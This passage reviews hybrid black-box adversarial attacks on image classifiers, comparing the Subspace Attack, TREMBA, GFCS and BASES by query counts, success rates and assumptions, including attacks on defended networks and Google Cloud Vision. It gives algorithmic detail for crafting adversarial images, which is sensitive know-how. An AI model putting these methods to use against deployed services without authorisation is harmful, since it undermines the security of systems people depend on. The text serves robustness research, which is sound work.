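The gains were smaller for targeted attacks. On the wide residual network, the median number of queries fell from 1,510 to 690, but the mean fell only from 5,003 to 4,360. Even with a cap of 50,000 queries, 4.4% of attacks failed, compared with 6.3% for the bandit attack.

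Yan and colleagues also attacked an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples made on other networks. Ordinary surrogates still lowered the median number of queries from 270 to 96. This is weak evidence about defended models in general, because the defence did little to stop query-based attacks. The bandit attack failed on 3.2% of images, slightly fewer than on the undefended Inception-v3.

None of these counts includes what it takes to train the surrogates. Another NeurIPS reviewer called the comparison with NES and the bandit attack unfair for that reason, and suggested counting each training image as one query. Spread over 1,000 attacks, 2,000 training images add two queries per attack, and the 75,000 images needed for the ImageNet surrogates add 75. On Inception-v3, an attacker would have to attack about 180 images before the queries saved made up for those 75,000. Someone who already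 had labelled photographs would not need the extra queries. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked for a discussion of what training the surrogates requires, and noted that the method had no theoretical justification.

A more basic weakness of the Subspace Attack is that it moves only along combinations of surrogate gradients. P-RGF reverts to random search when its surrogate is useless, but the Subspace Attack has no random directions to use. Yan and colleagues attributed its failures mainly to surrogate gradients that did not align with the target's. The queries also do not improve the surrogates, a limitation of both P-RGF and the Subspace Attack that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) criticised in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*. They retrained the surrogate during the attack so that its predicted score change for each perturbation matched the change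 the target had returned.

### TREMBA: training a generator on the surrogate

The Subspace Attack uses surrogate gradients computed for one image at a time. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, objected that such information is local and sometimes misleading. Their method, TREMBA, uses the surrogate to train a second network, a generator, to produce perturbations. The attacker then searches among the perturbations the generator can produce.

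The generator has two halves. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the code $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ expands a code into a perturbation of the full image:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(\mathcal{D}(z)).$$

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and the attacker doesn't need to clip the perturbation to the budget. In the ImageNet version, the encoder halves the width and height four times and ends with eight channels. A 224 × 224 image therefore gives a code of 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 values, about 1% of the original 150,528.

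In the first stage the attacker trains both halves to fool the surrogate, without querying the target. Let $F_s(x)_j$ be the surrogate's score for class $j$. For an untargeted attack, training minimises the hinge loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\Big(F_s(x+\delta)_y - \max_{j\ne y}F_s(x+\delta)_j,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

over many images. The first expression is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Training drives this lead below zero, at which point the surrogate makes a mistake, and continues until the rival leads by the margin $\kappa$. Huang and Zhang set $\kappa$ to 200, because perturbations that fool the surrogate by a wide margin transfer better. For a targeted attack with chosen class $t$, the first expression becomes $\max_{j\ne t}F_s(x+\delta)_j - F_s(x+\delta)_t$.

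The second stage is a query attack on the code. The attacker encodes the image and uses one query to check whether the decoded perturbation already fools the target. If it does not, they run NES. They draw $b$ codes $\nu_k$ from a Gaussian distribution around the current code, decode each into a perturbation, query the target and compute the same hinge loss, $\mathcal{L}_k$, from its scores. Then they update the code:

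$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\mathcal{L}_k\,(\nu_k - z).$$

Huang and Zhang used $b = 20$. By the $\sqrt{q/D}$ rule, 20 samples give an alignment with the true gradient of about 0.11 in 1,568 dimensions and 0.012 in the full image space.

### Why the generator's patterns should transfer

A PGD perturbation only has to work on one image and usually looks like noise, but a generator has to fool the surrogate on thousands of images, which favours patterns that work across many of them. When Huang and Zhang trained a generator to get images classified as tench, a kind of fish, its perturbations contained something like fish scales, and those for birds contained something like feathers. Classifiers generally rely on such features, so Huang and Zhang expected these patterns to affect an unknown target too.

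The pictures are suggestive but do not measure transfer. A comparison with AutoZOOM gives better evidence. AutoZOOM also searches a low-dimensional code, but its decoder is trained only to reconstruct images. In the targeted test on DenseNet-121, AutoZOOM succeeded on 32.0% of images and TREMBA on 98.5%. Shrinking AutoZOOM's code further, to 8 × 8 × 8 values, made the attack perform worse in untargeted tests. A small space is therefore not enough unless it also contains perturbations that fool classifiers.

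*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) shows the same problem in a toy example with a newer kind of generator, a diffusion model, which produces realistic data by removing noise in small steps. When the attacker ran NES between these steps, each denoising step pulled the sample back toward its original class, and the attack fooled the target in only 10% of runs.

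### Results of TREMBA

Huang and Zhang's main test was a targeted attack on ImageNet, with tench as the target class and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The surrogate was an ensemble of VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. In the table, "transferred start" means the attack began from a PGD perturbation made on the surrogates, and "P-RGF" refers to the coarse-grid version. Each cell gives the adjusted mean number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

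| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12,283 (94.9%) | 14,418 (93.9%) | 12,538 (95.7%) | 10,276 (97.8%) |
| NES, transferred start | 6,854 (96.3%) | 8,737 (96.0%) | 8,627 (96.6%) | 9,375 (98.0%) |
| P-RGF | 6,951 (96.1%) | 10,221 (90.3%) | 11,563 (91.8%) | 14,596 (88.9%) |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 2,262 (98.1%) | 6,309 (93.6%) | 7,263 (94.7%) | 10,048 (91.6%) |
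| TREMBA | 853 (98.5%) | 1,206 (96.4%) | 1,124 (98.5%) | 1,210 (99.2%) |

The adjustment charges failures at the cap of 50,000 queries, but only those that put a method behind the most successful one. If method $i$ succeeds on a share $s_i$ of images with a mean of $q_i$ queries, and $s_{\max}$ is the best success rate, its adjusted mean is

$$q_i^* = \frac{(s_{\max}-s_i)\times 50{,}000 + s_i\,q_i}{s_{\max}}.$$

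On DenseNet-121, P-RGF with a transferred start averaged about 5,540 queries per success, or 7,263 after the adjustment. TREMBA averaged 1,124, which the adjustment doesn't change because TREMBA had the best success rate. That is about a fifth of P-RGF's unadjusted figure and less than a sixth of its adjusted one.

TREMBA's advantage was largest on targets unlike the surrogates. P-RGF with a transferred start needed over four times as many queries on MobileNetV2 as on VGG-19, a close relative of one of the surrogates, while TREMBA needed only about 40% more.

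Huang and Zhang used 20 samples per step for every method, which suited plain P-RGF but not P-RGF with a transferred start. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121, raising the number to 50 reduced the queries that P-RGF with a transferred start needed from 806 to 427. TREMBA did best with 10 samples, needing 150 queries. When these two methods use their best settings, TREMBA's advantage falls from a factor of 4.7 to 2.8.

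With a larger perturbation budget, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the search hardly mattered in untargeted attacks. TREMBA succeeded on every image against VGG-19 with a mean of eight queries. Since one NES step takes 20 queries, at least about two-thirds of the images must have fooled VGG-19 on the first query, as in a pure transfer attack.

P-RGF did badly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Against one network it succeeded on 39.9% of images, compared with 90.3% for NES and 92.6% for TREMBA, and starting from a transferred example lowered its success rate to 27.6%. A surrogate helps less on such small images, because 20 random directions in 784 dimensions already reach an alignment of about 0.16. But that does not explain why P-RGF did worse than NES, which uses no surrogate, and Huang and Zhang offered no explanation.

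They also attacked an ImageNet network defended by adversarial training and layers that remove noise from its internal features. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% of images, compared with 29.7% for NES and 32.5% for P-RGF. But the surrogate was another network with the same kind of defence, and an attacker may not have such a surrogate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) later tested 13 black-box attacks, including TREMBA, and found that even the most advanced ones struggled against simple adversarially trained models. Using defended surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

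Finally, Huang and Zhang attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a cap of 500 queries. TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images with a mean of eight queries. NES succeeded on seven, and P-RGF with a transferred start on six. The sample is small, and TREMBA beat NES by only two images. The success criterion was also loose, since any change in the service's top label counted, even a change to another correct label.

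### What TREMBA costs, and how far the two methods compare

TREMBA does much of its work before the attack, when it trains a generator. The ImageNet generator was trained on 49,000 images, with 500 passes through them. One generator can be used for any number of images, and the one trained at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ still outperformed the other methods at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $0.04$. But a targeted attack needs a new generator for each target class, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 generators. Huang and Zhang reported results for six classes. They suggested that a single generator could take the class as an input, but left this to future work. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced *BASES*, a hybrid attack that doesn't require training a generator.

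The query counts do not show which of the two methods is better. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, warn against directly comparing results obtained under different assumptions about the attacker, and the assumptions here differ on training data. Yan and colleagues trained their surrogates on images that the target had never seen. Huang and Zhang appear to have used standard pre-trained ImageNet networks as both surrogates and targets, which would mean the two shared a training set. In a CIFAR-10 test without dropout, the Subspace Attack needed a mean of 519 queries with surrogates trained on 2,000 separate images, but only 59 with surrogates trained on the target's own 50,000.

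## What the surrogate and the queries each contribute

Comparing a hybrid attack with NES shows whether a surrogate helps an attacker who is already querying the target. But a hybrid attack could beat NES by a wide margin and still do no better than a transfer attack with a few retries, so the comparison doesn't show whether queries help an attacker who already has good surrogates.

### What a surrogate adds to a query attack

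Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods is Easy*, argued that earlier hybrid attacks relied on their surrogates too cautiously. Their own attack, GFCS (short for "Gradient First, Coimage Second"), never estimates the target's gradient. The attacker takes steps that a surrogate suggests and keeps the ones that work:

1. Pick a surrogate at random from those not yet tried at the current image. Compute the gradient of its loss and scale it to length 1.
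2. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient, bring the image back inside the perturbation budget if necessary, and query the target. If the target's loss has not improved, try the opposite direction.
3. If either step improves the loss, keep the new image and start again with the full set of surrogates.
4. If every surrogate's gradient fails, try random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients until one improves the loss. Then return to step 1.

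The direction in step 4 comes from an earlier method, output-diversified sampling (ODS). The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, collects the weights in a vector $w$, and computes

$$d = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w^\top F_s(x)\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x\left(w^\top F_s(x)\right)\right\|_2},$$

where $F_s(x)$ is the list of the surrogate's class scores. For small changes to the image, the scores of a network with 1,000 classes can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions, which together form the coimage. Inception-v3 takes 268,203 input values, so the fallback ignores almost all of the image space. By the $d/D$ rule, this helps if the 1,000 directions contain more than about 0.4% of the squared length of the target's gradient.

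Lord and colleagues repeated the 2019 untargeted test of P-RGF with the same $\ell_2$ budget, the same cap of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but on 2,000 images. The table gives the median number of queries, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, default settings | 128 (99.95%) | 62 (100%) | 282 (99.25%) |
| P-RGF, other settings | 48 (99.9%) | 16 (99.95%) | 90 (99.0%) |
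| GFCS's fallback alone | 15 (99.65%) | 11 (99.9%) | 36 (98.5%) |
| GFCS | 6 (99.9%) | 4 (99.85%) | 18 (98.6%) |

Some of the apparent progress since P-RGF came from parameter choices. With the default settings of ODS-RGF, a later method that had seemed to improve on P-RGF, both methods use 10 random directions per step, and P-RGF needed a median of 16 queries on ResNet-50, against 33 for ODS-RGF. Lord and colleagues reduced the median for the fallback alone from 117 queries to 15 on VGG-16 by making its steps ten times longer. They also found that some published attacks on Inception-v3, which takes larger images than most networks, used surrogates built for smaller images without resizing the input. They fixed this coding problem for every method they compared.

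The GFCS results are reported only as medians, which hide a weakness on Inception-v3, where GFCS failed on 1.4% of images. If each failure used all 10,000 queries, failures would add about 142 queries per successful attack for GFCS, compared with 76 for P-RGF at its default settings. GFCS clearly needs fewer queries on the typical image, but the medians do not show which attack uses fewer in total.

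Surrogate gradients succeed more often without the fallback when the attacker uses more surrogates. With ResNet-152 alone, the gradient steps succeeded on 58.6% of images against VGG-16, 75.9% against ResNet-50 and 38.3% against Inception-v3. With four surrogates of different architectures, the figures were 98.7%, 96.5% and 80.2%. The attacker still checks each step with a query, so these are not pure transfer rates, but they show that extra surrogates can replace most of the searching the fallback would otherwise do.

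In targeted attacks on 1,000 images, GFCS needed its fallback for more than half of the images even with four surrogates, and would have failed on those images without it. It still used far fewer queries than the fallback alone. The fallback was also limited under a tighter budget. When Lord and colleagues cut the $\ell_2$ budget by more than half and used one surrogate, GFCS still had a higher success rate than ODS-RGF at low query counts, but its final success rate was slightly lower.

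GFCS's advantage over trying a fixed list of directions seems to come from computing the surrogate's gradient afresh at each image. Lord and colleagues tested whether a surrogate could help simply by revealing which patterns tend to fool networks. They collected adversarial directions from many images, extracted their principal components and used these as a fixed list of directions to try. The list worked much better than changing single pixels, but no better than a standard set of smooth wave patterns, which needs no surrogate. GFCS was far more efficient than either. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that the Subspace Attack failed less often when it recomputed surrogate gradients at every step.

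*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) uses surrogates in two other ways. One attack evolves a population of adversarial images on the surrogate, then continues the evolution on the target. The other builds on Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image, and uses the surrogate to find the regions where changes matter most. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two attacks needed 30% to 60% fewer queries than their counterparts without a surrogate, a saving similar to P-RGF's over RGF in 2019. The evolutionary attack succeeded more often than the patch attack but used more queries.

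### What queries add to a transfer attack

BASES uses surrogates much more heavily. Cai, Song and colleagues, who introduced it in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, gave the attacker a pool of up to 20 surrogates with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that add up to 1. For any set of weights, the attacker can run PGD on the surrogates' weighted loss and obtain a finished adversarial image:

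$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x':\ \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(x').$$

The attacker starts with equal weights on the surrogates and sends the resulting image to the target. If the image fails, they pick one surrogate and make two new images, one with its weight raised and one with its weight lowered. They query the target with both and keep the weights that gave the lower loss. The search has 20 dimensions, compared with 1,568 for TREMBA.

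Cai and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with $\varepsilon = 16/255$, twice the budget in TREMBA's main test. They allowed BASES 50 queries and the other attacks 500. The table shows the mean number of queries in targeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFCS | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| TREMBA | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
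| BASES | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

P-RGF almost never succeeded in the targeted test. In untargeted attacks, BASES averaged 1.2 queries, so roughly 80% or more of the attacks must have ended with the first image, before the target's outputs could affect the weights.

The surrogate pool strongly favoured the attack because it contained close relatives of each target. It included VGG-13 and VGG-16 when the target was VGG-19, two other DenseNets when it was DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 when it was ResNeXt-50. With only four surrogates, success was much harder to achieve on all three targets, though it rose quickly with more queries. Cai and colleagues also replaced the queries with the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, which a real attacker could not compute. This worked about as well as the queries, so better information about how to adjust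 the weights would not have helped much.

In a smaller test on 100 images against VGG-19, success rose from 54% with the first adversarial image to 96% after 50 queries. Cai and colleagues credited the gain to the search over weights. But each query in BASES also tries a new adversarial image, and repeated tries could raise the success rate even if the attacker ignored the target's scores. If each try had an independent 54% chance of success, four tries would reach about 96%. Real failures are not independent, since some pictures are harder to attack than others, but the calculation illustrates how retries alone could produce a large gain.

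Their label-only experiment comes close to separating the two explanations. The attacker ran BASES against VGG-19 and saved the images it generated. For each of six other networks, the attacker then submitted these images in their original order until one fooled the network, so the new target's answers did not influence the images. Almost every attack still succeeded on five of the networks. On the sixth, a vision transformer (ViT-L-16), success rose from 18% with the first image to 63% as more were tried.

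*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison systematically. It treats an ensemble attack as two parts, an attack on the surrogates and a refinement step that uses the target's answers to change something such as the surrogates' weights. It compares published attacks with a plain average of the surrogates and with other baselines that do not use queries to refine the attack. The 17 settings, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, include some with surrogates from the target's family of architectures, some with surrogates from different families, and some with targets trained to resist attacks. The benchmark lists eight hybrid attacks, including the Subspace Attack, GFCS, BASES and the method from *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, but not P-RGF or TREMBA.

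Success depended mostly on the surrogates. It was high when they resembled the target and fell sharply when they came from other families, where the published attacks did worse than the baseline. Brau and colleagues also found that using queries to refine the weights never beat the plain average. An attacker did better by keeping the weights fixed and using queries only to check whether an image worked.

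### How far the two results conflict

The results for GFCS seem to contradict this. With one surrogate, the fallback raised success against VGG-16 from 58.6% to 99.9%. The fallback uses random directions, and an attacker needs queries to find out which ones work.

Differences in the number of surrogates explain much of the conflict. With four surrogates, the fallback added only about one percentage point on VGG-16 but 19 on Inception-v3. TransferBench concerns ensembles, where the surrogates already account for much of the attack's success.

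The query budgets also differ. *TransferBench* examines attacks that claim high success after only a few queries, while Lord and colleagues allowed 10,000. Brau and colleagues found only that a few queries do little to improve an ensemble attack. Their result does not refute *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, where NES used thousands of queries to make targeted attacks succeed after transfer had failed.

Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with other query attacks, most of which also used surrogates, but not with a strong transfer attack that gets several attempts. Their gradient-only version is a weak substitute, because it stops making progress once no surrogate's gradient improves the loss, whereas a standard transfer attack keeps going. The fallback's 41-point gain on VGG-16 might therefore be smaller if measured against a better transfer attack.

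Studies disagree, though, about whether BASES needs to search over the weights. Cai and colleagues concluded that it does, but Brau and colleagues found that the search did not help. The finding by Brau and colleagues has better support, because they included the comparison that the original study lacked, and the replayed images in the original study also support it.

### Adversarially trained targets

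Hybrid attacks do much worse against targets with modern adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 4/255$, a quarter of the budget in the BASES tests. LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network and 2.17% against one defended by a 2020 adversarial training method. BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images against the most robust targets. Replacing its surrogates with adversarially trained ones raised this to 12.55%.

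How the surrogates were trained therefore matters, as does their architecture. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, shows the same pattern. Newer defences may therefore help attackers too, because publishing a robust model gives everyone a better surrogate for attacking other robust models. Djilani and colleagues found no consideration of this risk in any of the top 20 defences on a public ImageNet leaderboard.

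Some earlier tests overstated how well hybrid attacks work against defended networks. Lord and colleagues found that GFCS was the most efficient attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3, but that network had trained only on single-step adversarial examples, and its developers had already acknowledged that it was vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Against a strong defence, even an attacker with full access to the network will fail on many images, so the black-box setting does not fully explain the low success rates of BASES.

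Other defences interfere with the queries. Djilani and colleagues describe one that adds random noise to each input to disrupt gradient estimation, and another that alters the returned scores to mislead the attacker while preserving the classifier's accuracy. The second would make it hard for a GFCS attacker to tell which steps to keep. It would probably do little against a finished transfer image, which succeeds as long as the classifier gives it the wrong label.

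### Could a real attacker do this?

Suya and colleagues classify black-box attackers by whether they can query the target before sending the final image, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the data they start with. They also consider whether the attacker can download suitable pretrained models. The hybrid attacks above need nearly all of these conditions to be favourable at once. Each condition is plausible by itself. For example, an attacker who owns a device containing an encrypted model can query the model without limit, and public ImageNet classifiers are easy to find. But a face-recognition service may return only "match" or "no match", and an attacker trying to get malware past a company's filter may be unable to query the filter first.

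Access to full class scores is a particularly strong assumption, since some services return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues adapted full-score attacks to this setting. The adapted attacks outperformed previous methods for partial scores but did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. The query counts for P-RGF or GFCS are therefore a poor guide to how many queries an attack would need against services that return partial scores. Ma and colleagues showed with Prior-OPT that surrogates can still help when the target returns only a label.

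The surrogates in most experiments also have an advantage that a real attacker may lack. Lord and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues in their main tests, used public ImageNet models as both surrogates and targets, so both had learned the same categories from the same photographs. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, 2025) reports that such prior knowledge leads researchers to overestimate how well attacks transfer. Cai and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Vision is a better test, because they did not know the service's models or its full set of labels. BASES succeeded on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries, although any change in the top label counted as a success, as in TREMBA's test on the same service.

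The value of saving queries also depends on what limits the attacker. At the price of $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues cited, reducing the median from 128 queries to 6 saves about 29 cents per image. The saving matters more if the service limits the number of queries or monitors them for suspicious activity. Query counts also leave out the computing time a hybrid attacker needs. BASES took about 18 seconds on one graphics card to prepare each query with 20 surrogates, compared with 2.4 seconds with four. Suya and colleagues recommend including local running time when comparing attacks.

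Lord and colleagues were more interested in what GFCS reveals about neural networks than in whether an attacker would realistically have both class scores and surrogates, a question on which they took no position. GFCS takes every direction it tries from a surrogate, so its success means that networks with different architectures respond to many of the same changes in an image. That result is useful even if no real attacker meets the attack's conditions, but it comes from convolutional networks trained on the same data. Lord and colleagues left open whether some classes of networks learn features different enough to make the attack fail.
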